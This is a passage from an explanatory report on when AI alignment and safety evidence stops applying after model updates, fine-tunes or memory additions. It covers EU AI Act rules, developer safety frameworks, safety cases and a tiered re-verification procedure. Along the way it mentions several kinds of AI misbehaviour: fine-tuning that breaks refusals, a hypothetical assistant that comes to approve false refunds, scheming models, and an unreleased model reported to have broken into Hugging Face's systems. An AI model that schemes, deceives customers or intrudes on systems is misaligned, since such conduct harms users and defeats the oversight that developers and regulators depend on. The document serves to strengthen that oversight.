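| Original training | 18 trillion | 1.6 × 10²⁴ |
| One-third threshold | 6 trillion | 5.3 × 10²³ |
| Harmful fine-tune | 3 million | 2.6 × 10¹⁷ |

The harmful fine-tune falls short of the threshold by a factor of about 2 million. The number of weights is the same in every row, so it cancels out and the rule only compares token counts. To reach the threshold, fine-tuning would have to use a third as many tokens as the original training, or 12 billion examples of this length.

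The result does not depend much on the assumptions. With 1,000 tokens per example and ten passes, the fine-tune would still be 100,000 times too small. The formula probably also overstates the compute used, because Rao and colleagues trained a LoRA adapter, which needs somewhat less. Under the fixed threshold for models of this kind, the fine-tune would be about 126,000 times too small.

In one of its worked examples, the Commission assumes a graphics processor running at 50% of its peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second. At that rate, one processor would finish the harmful fine-tune in about nine minutes but would need 34 years to reach the threshold.

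Providers are also allowed an error of up to 30% when they estimate training compute. For this model, 30% is about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, nearly 2 million times the compute used for the harmful fine-tune.

Changes to the deployment configuration use no training compute, so the 2025 edits to Grok's instructions would have scored zero, as would the support assistant's new memory.

### The case for counting compute

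This test is slightly unfair, because the Commission designed the rule to decide who has to write the documentation and who answers to regulators, not to detect misalignment. Compute has real advantages for assigning those responsibilities.

A company can estimate training compute in advance from the amount of data, or from the number of processors and how long they will run. It doesn't need the original weights or an agreed set of tests. A regulator can check the estimate against invoices and logs. A behavioural threshold would be much easier to dispute, since the result could depend on the prompts and the grader.

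A relative threshold also adjusts for model size. Training on the same amount of data takes more compute for a larger model, so a single FLOP limit would catch modest changes to large models but miss extensive changes to small ones.

The rule also spares small companies the duties of a model provider. Thousands of businesses may fine-tune the same model to answer customers or summarise documents, and few could afford to comply with those duties. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the high threshold as a way to let the vast majority of developers build on existing models "without excessive regulatory burden".

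Compute is a poor guide to how much a model has changed, though. On Technology's Legal Edge, the law firm DLA Piper says it has seen fine-tuning on modest amounts of data quickly change a model's capabilities. The guidelines can accommodate this in principle, because compute is only an indicator and a small modification that greatly increased systemic risk might still make the modifier a provider. But the FAQ presents the one-third figure as the test, so a modifier far below it would have little reason to check whether it had become a provider.

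The Commission also justifies the threshold on the grounds that the original provider cannot reasonably be expected to anticipate how a modification above it will change systemic risk, so the modifier takes over as provider. This seems to imply that the original provider's own assessment should cover smaller modifications. If so, a provider whose model has systemic risk should test what happens when a customer fine-tunes it on a few thousand bad examples.

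### Could the law measure behaviour instead?

The Commission's research centre published a study of this option, *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025). It proposes two ways to measure how much a modified model's behaviour differs from the original's.

Their preferred method gives each model a score in four broad cognitive domains and adds up the absolute differences:

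d = Σ |C_original,i − C_altered,i|

They prefer a sum to the largest single difference because a sum can track successive updates. If one update raises a score by 0.2 and the next raises it by 0.3, the total distance is 0.5. If the second update lowers the score by 0.2 instead, the total distance is 0.

The other method compares the models' answers to individual multiple-choice questions. It corrects for the agreement that two unrelated models with the same accuracy would reach by chance:

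κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose both models answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. Two unrelated models with that accuracy would agree on about 65% of the questions. If these two agree on 90%, κ is about 0.71, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

The preferred method would be a bad test of whether an alignment verdict still holds, because a model that adopted harmful aims but kept all its skills would be at distance zero from the original. Pacchiardi and colleagues recognise that a model's propensities (what it tends to do) may change in this way, and suggest adding a propensity profile in future work. Comparing individual answers is more promising here, since an auditor could ask about deception or request harmful help.

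They set no threshold for either method, and argue that choosing one is a policy decision with no objectively right answer. They also consider easier substitutes for testing, such as the cost of the modification, the compute, the amount and variety of data, and the size of the weight update. They recommend experiments on each common type of modification to find out whether any of these predicts a change in behaviour. For example, researchers could quantize several models by rounding their weights to 8, 6 and 4 bits, and test how far each model's capabilities shift. Without such experiments, nobody can say how much change in behaviour the one-third threshold corresponds to.

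### Substantial modification of high-risk systems

For high-risk systems, the AI Act regulates the whole product. Before selling one, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against requirements such as accuracy, robustness, human oversight and risk management. A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. Under Article 3(23), a change made after the system goes on sale or into use is substantial if it meets both of these conditions:

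1. The provider did not foresee or plan the change in the first assessment.
2. The change affects the system's compliance with the requirements, or alters the purpose for which the provider had it assessed.

This definition suits the problem of outdated verification results much better than the compute rule does. It has no minimum size, so a nine-minute fine-tune can qualify. It also covers the whole system, including the software around the model. The Act lists a new operating system and a new software architecture as examples of changes that may affect compliance. An ordinary customer-service tool probably isn't a high-risk system, but if the support assistant were one, adding memory in May could require a new assessment even though the weights stayed the same.

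The definition depends on someone knowing whether the change affected compliance. If the March update made the assistant less robust and no one noticed, the provider may sincerely conclude that the modification was not substantial and skip the assessment that would have revealed the problem. So a provider would need to run at least some tests after every update to apply the definition properly.

*High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) illustrates how people could disagree about whether a modified system is a new one. A hospital uses an AI system to sort emergency patients into high and low priority. After an outbreak of respiratory disease, the provider retrains the system overnight for about a month and adds new fairness constraints and a new kind of explanation. Hospital engineers make further changes without the provider's direct oversight. Accuracy remains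 stable, and the provider insists that the system is still the same one. Many clinicians disagree and want a full reassessment.

Ferrario proposes that a system remains the same only if three things stay constant: its function, the list of commitments it has to meet (such as accuracy, fairness and explainability), and how well it meets them overall. By this standard the hospital's system has probably become a new one, unless the provider planned for the changes in advance. The proposal is useful because it makes the provider write down what has to stay constant. For alignment, one commitment might be that the assistant does not deceive customers, with a stated test and a maximum failure rate. But the overall score could stay the same despite a serious failure in one commitment, as could Rath's stability index.

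Changes that fall short of a substantial modification can still matter to users. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) describes how an updated system can give a different answer to the same input without even expert users being able to say why. A doctor who has learned when to trust the old version may rely on the new one in the wrong situations. Telling users about every update would overwhelm them, so Ferrario and Hatherley suggest disclosing those that cross set thresholds.

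The EU has postponed these rules to 2 December 2027 for systems classified by their use and to 2 August 2028 for systems covered by product regulation, as Barnes & Thornburg's *European Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* sets out. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a study by the think tank CERRE, reports that the AI Office was still preparing guidance on substantial modification in June 2026.

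### Approving changes in advance

Some products are designed to keep learning, and reassessing them after every change would make this impractical. Article 43(4) therefore exempts some changes to high-risk systems that continue to learn. A change is not substantial if the provider predetermined it at the first conformity assessment and described it in the technical documentation.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a similar arrangement for medical software, called a predetermined change control plan. As Ferrario and Hatherley explain, the manufacturer states which kinds of change it expects to make and how it will keep the product safe and effective. It also monitors how the product performs in real use. For example, a company might plan to retrain a scan-reading program every quarter on images from new hospitals. It could commit to releasing each version only if that version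 still finds at least 95% of tumours in a fixed set of scans.

This works well when the manufacturer can identify the important failures beforehand. The tumour test measures what the doctor cares about, however retraining changed the weights. For the support assistant, a plan could allow monthly fine-tuning on customer conversations and require January's alignment tests to be repeated each time.

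Describing the planned training isn't enough by itself, because a description such as "monthly fine-tuning on customer conversations" covers both a harmless dataset and one that contains a few hundred bad answers. Pacchiardi and colleagues know of no technique that lets a provider calculate in advance how far a given amount of fine-tuning might change a model's behaviour, and they doubt that one will appear soon. A plan for a language model would therefore have to rely on the tests it requires after each update.

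The exemption may also matter for memory. Pacchiardi and colleagues argue that a model that remembers facts about its users has not itself changed, because only its input is different, though they accept that the system around it may have adapted. On this reading, the assistant's daily notes would not create a new model, but a provider of a high-risk system would be wise to describe in its first assessment what the memory may store.

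### Disclosure in California and yearly audits in New York City

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most powerful AI models, requires developers to publish a transparency report when they release a new model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting the developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Large developers must also summarize in the report their assessment of catastrophic risks, which under the law include a model evading the control of its developer or user.

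The law does not define "substantially modified". It requires large developers to explain, in a published safety framework, how they decide when a modification is substantial enough. A developer can therefore use any of the measures described so far, or none of them. But because the criterion is published, the public can compare it with what the developer does.

In New York City, employers may use an automated hiring tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year, whether or not the tool has been modified. The deadline is easy to check, and no one has to argue about whether an update was important. But a company could retrain its tool the day after one audit and use it for the rest of the year without a new audit.

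The two approaches would work better together, because a yearly audit limits how long a change can go unnoticed and a rule about modifications covers the changes the developer knows about. For the support assistant, an annual audit in January would not have caught the March and May updates until the following year. A rule about modifications would have covered both if the developer considered them substantial.

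## What makes developers and auditors test a model again?

Where the law does not require a new assessment, developers follow their own rules. The largest developers publish safety frameworks that state when they will evaluate a model for severe risks, such as helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks, or committing sabotage itself. An ordinary support assistant would usually fall outside these frameworks, but they show what developers treat as a good reason to test again.

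### What prompts a new evaluation

Google DeepMind comes closest to measuring change from a fixed reference. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company makes a full "critical capability assessment" before it first releases a new frontier model. After further training, it compares new checkpoints with the last one it fully assessed, using general benchmark scores and the model's size, origin and types of input. A new version needs another full assessment if it is materially more capable and the company believes the added capability could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. Google DeepMind gives no numerical threshold for either condition.

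Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) relies more on elapsed time. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. It adds a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any model whose risks it has already analysed publicly. For a model used only inside the company, it publishes an analysis within 30 days of determining that the risks from misalignment or automated research are significantly greater than those it has analysed before.

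Both companies compare a new model with models they have already assessed, not just with the previous version, so a series of small improvements can add up and trigger a new analysis.

OpenAI ties its reviews to who can use the model. Its post *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes three stages: research in isolated environments, use by employees, and release to outsiders. A model needs a safety review to advance to the next stage, and OpenAI also requires evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. An update to a public model does not enter a new stage, so it is less clear how much review it would get.

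An incident can lead a developer to change its safety rules. In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then strengthened its safeguards and alignment requirements. By August it was rewriting its main safety document, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

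Compute matters less in Anthropic's policy than in EU law. Anthropic's current triggers for a risk analysis do not include compute. An earlier version of the policy required a safety margin that allowed for a sixfold increase in scale, but Anthropic (2026) reports in its history of the policy that its methods could not predict such a margin with confidence.

None of these triggers is a measured distance between weights, outputs or representations.

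### Capabilities come before values

Most of the triggers concern what a model can do. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists capability thresholds first among the elements that twelve developers' policies share. Under Google DeepMind's framework, a model below every threshold is an acceptable risk because it should lack the abilities needed to cause severe harm. The company considers a model's tendencies only once the model reaches a threshold. If the March update gave the support assistant harmful aims but no new abilities, the update would not meet Google DeepMind's conditions for another full assessment.

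Anthropic's rule for internal models is broader, because a change in values could increase the risk from misalignment even if capabilities stayed the same. But someone at Anthropic would have to notice the change first.

A reasonable argument for putting capabilities first is that a weak model with bad values can do only limited damage, and that abilities are easier to test than aims. This argument weakens as models improve. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgments than it would like.

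Capability triggers can also be ambiguous. Fortune (2026) reports that safety experts claimed OpenAI had failed to apply required safeguards against misalignment after GPT-5.3-Codex reached the "high" level of cybersecurity risk. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only if the model could also work independently for long periods, and that the model had not shown this ability. The models in the Hugging Face incident reportedly operated independently for days.

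### What a new model inherits from the last one

Anthropic publishes a system card with each new model, and most of the alignment evidence in its 2026 cards is new. For Claude Opus 5, some of the evidence came from earlier versions of the model, because Anthropic screened transcripts from training, when the weights were still changing.

Earlier models serve mainly as a standard of comparison. If Anthropic had assumed the previous model's verdict also applied to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, it would have missed that they handle conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than the previous model did.

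Anthropic is more willing to carry over its risk analysis from one model to the next. When a more capable model requires a separate analysis, Anthropic describes how that model's capabilities and tendencies change the earlier conclusions. It also expects to analyse similar models together in its Risk Reports if it can justify grouping them.

Whether developers write a new analysis has depended mainly on how capable the new model is. When Anthropic launched Opus 4.5, it promised a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5's capabilities, and it published one for Opus 4.6. That promise would not have covered a successor with the same capabilities but worse values, although the alignment tests for its system card might have revealed the problem.

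### How long does a safety case last?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In 2025, Google DeepMind published one about scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims the developer did not intend. The company argued that a scheming model would need both exceptional stealth and situational awareness (an understanding of its own circumstances) to cause severe harm, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not have both.

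This argument makes no claim about the model's aims, so a change in values would not undermine it. A gain in ability would.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examines how long the safety case should remain valid. Google DeepMind extended it to "immediate successors" within four months, but did not tie this limit to anything measurable. Barrett and colleagues object that the company is working to add the abilities whose absence the case relies on. For example, situational awareness makes a model a better agent, and understanding what people think makes it a better chatbot. Ordinary product development could therefore invalidate the case well before the four months are over.

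They recommend that a safety case state the model version, deployment context and capability levels it applies to, and list the events that require reassessment, such as a model update, a jump in capability or a wider deployment. Google DeepMind did not specify whether its case covered only the model or also its scaffolding, memory and tools. If the support assistant's safety case left this out too, nobody could tell from it whether the May update still fell within its scope.

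The reviewers had limited contact with Google DeepMind and could not tell whether the company had used the case to approve a deployment or had published it only as research. Their review took six people about one day a week for three months. If they had started on the day the case took effect, it would have been valid for only one more month when they finished. Working full-time, the same team would have needed about three weeks.

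### A register of evidence

A single expiry date treats all the evidence alike, although some of it may have nothing to do with the part that changed. Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, proposes a register that gives each piece of evidence its own conditions. An entry records the claim, the configuration tested, the date of the evidence, a review date and the components on which the evidence depends. The developer marks each dependency as critical, relevant or peripheral. When a component changes, the developer classifies the change by size and looks up the response:

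| Dependency on the changed component | Patch | Minor change | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Review | Retest | Invalid |
| Relevant | No effect | Review | Retest |
| Peripheral | No effect | No effect | Review |

In a review, a person confirms that the evidence still holds. If the response is "retest", the developer cannot use the evidence for new decisions until it repeats the test, but an existing approval can continue until a stated deadline. Invalid evidence no longer supports the claim, which becomes unresolved.

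Suppose the developer of the support assistant has two pieces of evidence from January. One shows that the assistant does not deceive customers, and depends critically on the model. The other shows that a server rejects refunds above a fixed limit, whatever the model writes, and depends only on the server's software. A major change to the model invalidates only the evidence about deception, so the developer does not have to repeat the server test.

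The register's weakness is that someone has to decide how large a change is. If that person judges by the amount of data, the ten harmful examples that broke Llama 2's refusals would look like a patch, and the table would require only a review. A safer rule for alignment evidence would be to treat every change to the weights as major until tests show otherwise.

Srivastava also leaves the accumulation of small patches out of the model and advises organisations to set their own cumulative limit. Without one, a hundred patches to a relevant component would have no effect on the evidence. The register can also fail if the developer forgets to list a dependency. Srivastava calls the register an untested proposal and illustrates it only with an invented refund agent.

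### Aviation's rule for software tools

Aviation puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to keep using old evidence. Zietsman (2026), in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, describes how this works under DO-330, a standard for software tools used in certifying aircraft software. A tool that has already qualified is treated as follows:

- If the tool, its operating environment and its requirements are all unchanged, it stays qualified.
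- If only the environment has changed, the applicant must show that the new environment is equivalent and that the requirements still apply. Otherwise the qualification lapses.
- If the tool itself has changed, the applicant must requalify it, after analysing which parts of the earlier evidence remain valid.

Under this rule, a change counts if it affects the relationship between the tool's outputs and what the certification has to establish, regardless of the change's size. The rule could therefore cover even a tiny fine-tune, as could the EU's test for high-risk systems.

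It would also be demanding. The May update changed only the assistant's environment, but the developer could hardly argue that an assistant with memory is equivalent to one without it. For the March update, the developer would have to work out which of the January evidence still applied to the new weights. No known method can do this reliably, so in practice the developer would have to repeat the alignment tests after almost every weight update.

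Zietsman acknowledges that aviation's certification methods fail for AI systems, partly because nobody can trace a neural network's behaviour to written requirements. He instead proposes similar expiry rules for the documents that govern an AI system, such as system prompts.

A company that gets its model from a supplier might not know that its test evidence is out of date. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that the company cannot freeze the configuration it tested if the supplier updates the model without notice.

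### The cost of testing too often

Frequent testing costs money and can lower the quality of each test. Anthropic's first policy required evaluations every three months. Anthropic finished one round three days late and said the extra time improved the evaluations. In October 2024 it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushing the work. But if the support assistant's developer tested only in January and July, customers would use the March version for about four months before anyone tested it.

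Whether a full verification is worth its cost depends on how much harm it could prevent. Suppose it costs $100,000 and would detect any break in alignment. If about 2% of updates break alignment, as assumed earlier, the verification is worth paying for when an undetected break would cost more than about $5 million.

A cheap test can help the developer decide which updates to verify fully. With the sensitivity and false-alarm rate assumed earlier, an alarm raises the chance of a break to about 10% and lowers the break-even point to about $1 million. Without an alarm, the chance is about 0.9% and the break-even point rises to about $11 million. These figures are invented, but they show why a developer might reasonably skip full verification after some updates to a support assistant. If a model's failure could cause billions of dollars in damage or kill many people, full verification would be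 worthwhile after every update, whatever the result of the cheap test.

Models that learn during deployment may change faster than anyone can test them. If verification takes two weeks and the weights change every night, the results apply to a model that is already 14 updates old. The developer could let a separate copy learn and release it only after testing, perhaps once a month. Customers would wait longer for improvements, but they would never use an untested version.

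For systems that adapt through retrieved documents or live data, Zietsman suggests re-evaluating after certain events, such as when the document collection has changed by more than a set amount. A similar trigger for weights would be less reliable, because a small weight change can have a large effect. Monitoring the model in use would help, but it often detects failures only after they have reached a customer.

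### A tiered procedure for the support assistant

The procedure below combines the methods described so far. It is not established practice, and its steps would need testing together before anyone relied on them.

| Step | When | What the developer does | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Identity check | Every day and before each release | Compares the file hash and the configuration with the January record | If they match, the verdict still applies to the conditions it covered. If not, go to step 2. |
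| 2. Cheap behavioural test | After any mismatch | Sends the January probe set to both versions, including harmful requests and subjects unrelated to the update | A new kind of failure or an unusually large divergence leads to step 4. Otherwise, go to step 3. |
| 3. Diffing | After step 2 finds no problem | Looks for unexpected differences and writes new tests for them | A harmful or unexplained difference leads to step 4. Otherwise, the developer may use the new version provisionally. |
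| 4. Full verification | After an alarm or incident, when the assistant gains a new component or power, and by a fixed date | Repeats the whole alignment assessment, including the new tests | If the version passes, it becomes the new reference. |

The March update fails the identity check because its hash has changed. Suppose the behavioural test finds no problem, but Diff Mining shows that "refund" has become more likely than in a harmless control. The developer writes new prompts about refunds and finds that the assistant now approves false claims. The developer should then either correct the training data and start again from the January checkpoint or, if it still wants to use the March version, send that version for full verification.

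The May update leaves the hash unchanged, but the configuration no longer matches the record. The January testers never examined the new memory component, so the assistant needs a full verification with memory switched on. After that, the daily identity check should compare the rules for what the memory may store, since the notes are supposed to change.

Passing steps 2 and 3 does not renew the January verdict. Provisional use should therefore have a deadline, as it does in Srivastava's register, and the developer should not give the assistant new tools or permissions until it has passed step 4. The developer also needs a limit on how far the assistant may move from the January checkpoint over several updates. The developer can set the alarm levels from earlier updates that passed full verification.

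The developer should also fully verify a random sample of the versions that pass steps 2 and 3. Otherwise it would have little idea how often those steps miss a serious change. If the assistant later gained the power to move large sums of money, the developer should stop allowing provisional use and fully verify every new set of weights before release.
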